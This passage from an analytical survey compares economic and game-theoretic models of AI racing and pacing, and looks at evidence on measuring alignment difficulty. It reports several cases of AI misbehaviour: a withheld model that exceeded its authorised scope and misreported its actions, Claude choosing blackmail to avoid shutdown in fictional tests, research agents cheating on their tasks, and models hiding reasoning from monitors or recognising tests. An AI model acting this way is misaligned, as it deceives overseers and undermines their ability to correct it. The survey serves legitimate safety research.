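Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk over time. Suppose it falls at a rate *d* per year. Another year of waiting then saves about 1,400*dP* years of life per person through lower risk, and people also live through the year itself. But one person in 40 dies during that year and misses an expected 1,400(1 − *P*) years, an average loss of 35(1 − *P*) per person. The gain equals the loss when

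*P* = 34/(35 + 1,400*d*),

and it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to that level. At *d* = 0 the formula gives 97 percent again. The next table applies it to a current risk of 50 percent.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Highest risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
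| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The values are the same in every row, and only the assumption about safety research changes. The advice moves from launching immediately to waiting nine years, then back towards a short wait. Bostrom notes that very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little when progress is slow and a short wait is enough when it is fast.

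In another version, safety progress speeds up sharply once researchers can study a complete AGI system, then slows. For many settings, the best plan is then to reach AGI quickly and pause before deploying it, often for months or a few years. If researchers can also test the system, the best launch date depends on the results, and is sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it fails.

Fudenberg and Koh's two papers allow a looser comparison. In *Racing to Ruin*, danger comes only from developing stronger technology, and nobody does safety research. Waiting doesn't make the technology safer, so the only useful restraint is to stop for good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a rising threshold lets firms continue safely at a slower pace. But the papers differ in more than their treatment of alignment, because firms in *Racing to Ruin* also can't restart after they stop.

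### The main models compared

The next table compares the main models, scenarios and games. Its last column gives the advice that follows from each, whether or not it was originally stated as a recommendation.

| Model, scenario or game | How alignment enters | Can the players change it? | What harder alignment means | Advice on racing, cooperation and pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Cost | They choose how much safety to buy, but not its price | Safety slows teams more | Fewer and friendlier teams; nothing on pace |
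| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Cost, paid from a limited budget | Yes | The same safety budget removes less risk | Mergers, binding commitments or a cautious public project, in some settings |
| *To regulate or not* | Cost and lost speed | They choose safe or unsafe work | Slower safe work, or likelier setbacks | Regulation if setbacks are moderately likely |
| Jones, on growth | Fixed yearly hazard | Only by using AI less | A higher hazard | Limited use of AI, or none |
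| *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* | Probability that spending lowers | Yes | Spending removes less risk | Large safety budgets, if spending works |
| Roussel and colleagues | Fixed probability for a country that races | Only by pausing | Racing adds more risk | A moratorium, if a catastrophe is costly enough |
| Bostrom | Probability that falls with time | Only by waiting | A higher initial risk, or a slower fall | Often fast development, then a short pause |
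| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Hazard that technology and wealth can lower | Yes | Technical solutions arrive later | Usually some growth, not stagnation |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Hazard from each advance | Only by stopping | Each advance is more dangerous | A joint stop, supported by trust |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Moving threshold | No | A slower threshold, or more danger above it | Development at the threshold's pace, with visible progress |
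| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Probability of safety that rises with time | Only by waiting | Slower learning | Shared prizes, or penalties for deploying first |
| Gan, on racing labs | Stock | Only through their speed | A lower safety yield | A common speed rule, or immediate publication of capability findings |
| Gan, on risk ceilings | Stock | Yes, through the regulator's rule | A lower safety yield | Safety research first, then development |
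| Gan, on agreements | Stock | Yes | A lower safety yield | A mutual pause that inspectors can verify |
| *AI 2027* | Milestone, then moving threshold | Yes, as the writers decide | Training methods fail for longer | A slowdown rather than a race |
| *Plan A* | Threshold, stock and milestone | Yes | A longer halt | An international slowdown of about ten years |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Stock of safety measures, with a final judgment or die roll | They choose the effort, but not the odds | A stricter facilitator, or worse odds | No fixed advice; good outcomes often needed cooperation |
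| RAND's Day After AGI | Facts of the scenario | Hardly at all | A more dangerous AI in the scenario | Preparation for a crisis |

### Why each representation favours certain advice

In a model where nobody learns about safety, delay can't make development safer. Gan shows that going more slowly without gaining safety knowledge increases state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. If the 50 percent risk in the worked example were all state risk, developing at half speed would double the cumulative hazard and raise the risk to 75 percent. If it were all step risk, the risk would stay at 50 percent.

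Such a model can still imply that AI shouldn't be built at all, as Jones's does when the hazard is high enough. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* assumed that a pause lowers the hazard, and originally found that most pauses weren't worthwhile. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code that had searched for the best pause. With the error corrected, a pause is worthwhile in some further cases. The result therefore depended on the calculation as well as on the assumed benefit of a pause.

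An exogenous threshold rules out recommending that anyone fund safety research, because the players can only slow down. Suppose the threshold in the worked example rose a third faster, at *g* = 2/3. A one-year wait would then remove all the risk, whereas before it took two years. Faster research would be extremely valuable, but nobody in the model can fund it.

The rate of safety learning is also exogenous in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) removes this restriction. It proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the gains from the race to speed up safety learning and eventually close the "suicide region", where developers deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Faster learning may not be enough, because rivals in the *Strategic Preemption* model respond to it by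 deploying sooner. The scheme would also have to change what they gain by being first.

When a model treats safety only as something that slows a team down, the advice is about the competitors. Armstrong and colleagues see little chance of changing µ, so they recommend mergers, joint projects and trust, which reduce the number of teams or their enmity. Safety work doesn't accumulate in this game, so there is no reason to do it early or share it.

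In a stock model, early research protects every later system, but that alone doesn't justify a slower pace. Gan shows that if the hazard comes only from the passage of time, and is equally high at every level of capability before any safety research, slowing down adds risk even though research continues. Delay is valuable in the baseline because most of the danger comes from later, stronger systems.

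### Conclusions that survive and conclusions that reverse

Making victory less valuable helps in all four representations. When safety is a cost, lower enmity reduces the risk. In the moratorium game, which has a fixed probability, a pause is easier to maintain when the winner gains a smaller advantage. With a threshold, firms are more willing to hold back if they profit less from their own advances. In Gan's race between labs, making the prize independent of speed lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent.

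Joint restraint also achieves more than restraint by one developer, but how much more varies greatly between models. In Armstrong and colleagues' game with two teams, if one team could make a binding promise of total safety, its rival could win more easily and would raise its own safety level from 0.5 to 0.82. The risk would fall from 50 to 12 percent, compared with zero if both teams were totally safe. In Gan's model, one careful lab lowers the risk only from 75 to 57 percent. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down while its rival always races gets only a temporary period of safety.

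Whether harder alignment makes developers hold back depends on how a model represents the difficulty. If harder alignment means that precautions slow teams down more, teams take more risks. If it means a higher fixed probability of catastrophe, countries can become more willing to pause together. In models with a threshold, restraint becomes harder to sustain if safety progress slows, but easier if the hazard above the threshold rises. In Gan's stock model, a lower safety yield makes labs race faster.

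Better safety research also has opposite effects in the two models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it makes mutual restraint easier because a faster threshold reduces the extra growth that a firm gains by racing. Gan's labs respond to it by speeding up, since a higher yield leaves them with less danger to avoid by slowing down.

Advice on pace depends most on whether safety improves with time or with technology. If it improves with time, a delay can lower the risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technological development brings safety solutions sooner and makes society richer, and therefore more willing to pay for safety. When dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk in this model is typically above zero and may be high. Growing more slowly than that reduces both consumption and safety.

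Some of the models' disagreements have little to do with alignment. Visible progress supports restraint in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* but not in Armstrong and colleagues' game, where teams can't respond to each other. Even when rivals can respond, transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, if firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster detection can make things worse up to a point, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again.

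## Can the difficulty of alignment be measured?

Much of the disagreement between the models is about four numbers: the probability of catastrophe, the alignment tax, the effort developers put into safety, and the safety yield. Researchers have some evidence about each, but almost none of it is in the units the models use.

### What experts believe about the probability of catastrophe

Modellers take this number from surveys or from their own judgment, as the AI Futures Project did with its example figure of 75 percent. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The middle half ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full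 range was 5 to 95 percent. In terms of cumulative hazard, the highest answer is nearly 60 times the lowest.

Most of these respondents had already decided to work on such risks, so their estimates are probably higher than those of AI researchers in general, whose median estimates for an extremely bad outcome are 5 to 10 percent. The question also covered catastrophe from any cause, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One didn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence.

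Estimates varied even more in a forecasting tournament with a question specifically about extinction caused by AI before 2100. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). Even without the highest and lowest 5 percent of answers, their estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

Differences of this size can change the policy conclusions drawn from a model. Suppose the moratorium game has two equally capable countries, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, a mutual pause is an equilibrium only when a catastrophe is at least 2.9 times as bad for each country as a safe victory is good. If the risk is 50 percent, a mutual pause is an equilibrium even when a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race.

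A survey answer also combines the difficulty of alignment with a guess about how people will respond to it. Someone who says 5 percent may think alignment is easy, or that it is hard but governments will slow AI down in time. Those two beliefs would be represented by different values in almost every model.

### What a safer system costs

The closest thing to a measured alignment tax comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. They rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The agents found an acceptable method for each of the ten failures, and every method needed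 only about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

For these failures, the tax can be close to zero. In *Racing to the Precipice*, that would mean a very small *k* and little reason to skimp on safety. But the researchers set out to find fixes with a low tax, so the result doesn't show how large the tax is for a typical fix. Human researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, but for three of those, none of their proposals both improved safety and passed the capability check.

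The check could also miss small losses, because it rejected a method only if the new score's whole margin of error was below the original model's score. If that margin were three points, a method that lowered the score by two points would pass. Anthropic, which published a summary of the study, acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged untested abilities.

The tax is much larger when a developer holds back a finished model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI gave up that improvement,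 at least for a time, for safety.

The episode is also evidence about the safety threshold. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). If OpenAI trained both models in much the same way, methods that were good enough for one model failed for a slightly stronger one, which suggests that alignment gets harder as capability grows. But this is only one case, and a flaw in one training run could have the same effect. The episode also shows that a developer can sometimes notice a problem and stop, which most threshold models assume.

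### How much effort developers put into safety

Developers rarely publish the share of their computing power or staff that works on safety. The 6 percent of research computing power that Gan reports for Anthropic covers one week at one company, so it may not hold for other weeks or companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a rougher comparison. Seven independent experts graded nine companies using published documents and survey answers from the five companies that responded. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a D or D+ for their preparations against existential risk, and the other six received an F. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause on their own if they approached certain dangers.

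The letter grades cast doubt on the assumption, in Gan's model of a race between labs, that every lab makes the same effort. If a catastrophe at any one lab harms everyone, the least careful lab may matter more than the average. But a modeller can't infer from a letter grade whether a company's safety share is 1 percent or 10 percent.

Even accurate spending figures could be misleading. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for the AI model behind each research agent and $150 an hour for human researchers, so a company that replaced people with agents could do more safety research while spending a smaller share of its budget on it. Extra money may also achieve little if there are too few skilled people, and attendees at the February summit broadly agreed that AI safety was limited by talent rather than funding. In that case, the world would be closer to the rows of Jones's table in which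 spending removes little risk.

### Why nobody has measured the safety yield

Gan's results depend most on the safety yield, which is also the hardest number to measure. Measuring it directly would require comparing how often catastrophes happen before and after a period of safety research, but no such catastrophe has happened.

The absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence about the size of the hazard. Suppose the most capable AIs had carried a hazard of 2 percent a month for the past three years. Humanity would still have had a 49 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If safety research had halved the hazard from the beginning, the chance would have been 70 percent. Nobody can tell these two cases apart from one history without a catastrophe. Even a good estimate of the hazard from past systems would be of little use for estimating the hazard from stronger ones.

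Researchers can count smaller failures instead. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's AI model Claude faces a fictional ethical dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests on average. After the researchers trained it on similar dilemmas, with answers in which the AI behaved well and explained its values, the rate fell to about 1 percent.

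If the hazard of catastrophe fell in the same proportion, this training would add 3.1 units to the stock of safety knowledge, as much as three years of research at Gan's baseline yield. But training on such close copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, so by that measure it would have added nothing. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaved in none of the dilemmas, which would imply an infinite stock. Until somebody knows how test scores relate to the chance of catastrophe, any estimate of the yield will depend on which test is used.

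### Alignment training that carries over and training that doesn't

Kutasov and colleagues got much better results with training that looked less like the test. They wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations also lowered misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about 1 percent, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and it improved the model's score in the broader audit. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about AIs acting admirably. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. The benefits also lasted through a further stage of training by trial and error.

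These findings suggest a higher safety yield and knowledge that stays useful in new situations, but they don't show whether that knowledge stays useful in much stronger systems. The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, although Anthropic has used them on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements.

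Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests a lower yield, or at least that the successes are not typical. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training barely carried over.

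The results may be mixed partly because the same training affects different models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. Li and colleagues used this effect to make alignment training work better, but it also means that a method's success on one model may depend partly on what that model learned earlier.

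Lindsey also says that reading an AI's written reasoning, which developers often do to catch misbehaviour, is becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Gan's equations, this corresponds to safety knowledge that fades as capability rises, one of the changes that more than doubled the risk under a common rule. It may also raise the alignment tax, because a developer that insists on readable reasoning gives up more as unwritten reasoning improves. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on replacement tools that examine a model's internal activity directly, but Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

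### Can AI speed up safety research?

Several models and scenarios assume that the difficulty of alignment can be measured, and there is now some direct evidence that it can. In the study by Chen and colleagues, teams of five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to two days, and their best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practised on.

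The comparison with people is less clear, because it sets the best of the agents' more than 150 attempts against an average human proposal. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the proposals of six experienced researchers closed 20 percent on average. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one, and the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

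Anthropic also tried the agents on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, spent 60 hours looking for ways to align it. The best method it found closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This supports the hope in *AI 2027* and *Plan A* that each generation of AI can help align the next, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

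An earlier experiment shows how a promising method can fail at a larger scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AIs smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent a week adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

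One of the agents' methods had scored 0.78 on small models. The researchers then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, where it improved the result by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they hadn't found the right way to draw out the larger model's knowledge. They may be right, but a developer in a hurry could also fail to find it.

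These experiments suggest that the safety yield rises with capability, which is a reason to save some of a slowdown for later. But the evidence is limited, because the agents worked on problems with a score to improve, whereas the greatest worry is failures that no test reveals. The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 work records, mostly because the agents' written reasoning revealed them. If stronger agents stop writing such reasoning down, people may not know which results to trust.

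### Why capability is easier to measure

Researchers can measure an AI's capabilities by giving it tasks, seeing whether it succeeds, and combining many such results into one scale. Anthropic used the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, to establish that Claude Sonnet 5 was weaker than Claude Opus 4.8. But the Future of Life Institute notes that AI systems increasingly reach the top of capability benchmarks, so researchers have to keep making harder ones.

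Good performance is also better evidence of capability than good behaviour is of alignment. An AI can't solve a hard problem without being capable of it, but a misaligned AI may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

Forecasts of capability vary widely too. Half of the February respondents gave a year between 2031 and 2036 as the one by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving, but in January 2026 Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Still, forecasters can check their capability forecasts as each date passes and adjust them, whereas someone who underestimates the difficulty of alignment may find out only from a catastrophe.

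Developers therefore have no common standard for when a system is safe enough. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Pachocki, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established".

### From alignment by default to decades of work

The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso is at the optimistic end, and left a job in AI safety because he believed current methods would be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* gives two of his reasons. The first is that AI models learn much about human values from the human writing they train on. The second is that AI improves gradually and new models are expensive, so no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, which lets developers fail many times and learn from their failures.

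David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In terms of cumulative hazard, this revision is equivalent to about two years of safety research in Gan's baseline.

Several researchers agree that alignment has gone well so far but expect the hard part to come later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub 2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones, because people will have to oversee systems smarter than themselves. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told the publication *Transformer* that researchers are still working "on easy mode". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has found that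 basic oversight methods work better than expected, but thinks many will fail once AI far exceeds human ability. In models of the AI race, these views correspond to a safety tax that rises steeply around human-level AI, and good results on today's systems are only weak evidence against such a rise.

Greenblatt also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and large investments in safety could bring it down to 7 percent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match what society accepts from nuclear reactors. At Gan's baseline yield, making AI a million times safer would take more than 13 years.

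The most pessimistic researchers doubt that trial and error will work. Eliezer Yudkowsky fears there isn't enough time for it before AGI arrives. MIRI wants a halt with no fixed end, and Kokotajlo thinks even ten years would probably be too short if humans had to do all the research themselves.

The optimists and pessimists largely agree about how today's models behave. They disagree about whether systems more capable than humans will fail in ways that people can see and correct, and nobody has such a system to test.

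### The measurement that would help most

Researchers can test whether safety methods that work on weaker models still work on stronger ones. A developer would apply one method, unchanged, to each new generation of models. It would compare each model with a version trained without the method, using tests that were not used to develop it. This would show what share of the method's original benefit remains after each increase in capability.

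The share of the safety stock that carries over to each new generation matters a great deal over several generations. Suppose early research adds 3 units to the stock, which cuts the hazard of the first system by 95 percent. If 90 percent of the stock carries over each time, that research still cuts the hazard by 83 percent after five generations. If only 70 percent carries over, the reduction is 40 percent. Early research, such as work done during a long pause, is therefore worth far more when the share is 90 percent.

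Repeated tests would also help modellers choose how to represent alignment. If a method kept working on every new model, that part of alignment would look like a problem that researchers can solve once. A steady decline in the method's effectiveness would fit a stock of knowledge that loses value, and a sudden collapse would fit a threshold.

The existing evidence consists of a few single steps, such as the methods that still worked after a 4.7-fold increase in model size and the one that failed on Claude Sonnet 4. Size is also an imperfect measure of capability. Researchers would need to test many more steps and publish the failures as well as the successes, because a method chosen for its high score will usually do somewhat worse when tested again.

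Such tests can't cover models stronger than those that already exist, and a model that recognises a test could make a method look better than it is. But researchers can start before the next frontier model arrives. Anthropic has released the software that ran its research agents, and anyone with enough computing power could use it to try the same methods on successive generations of freely available models.
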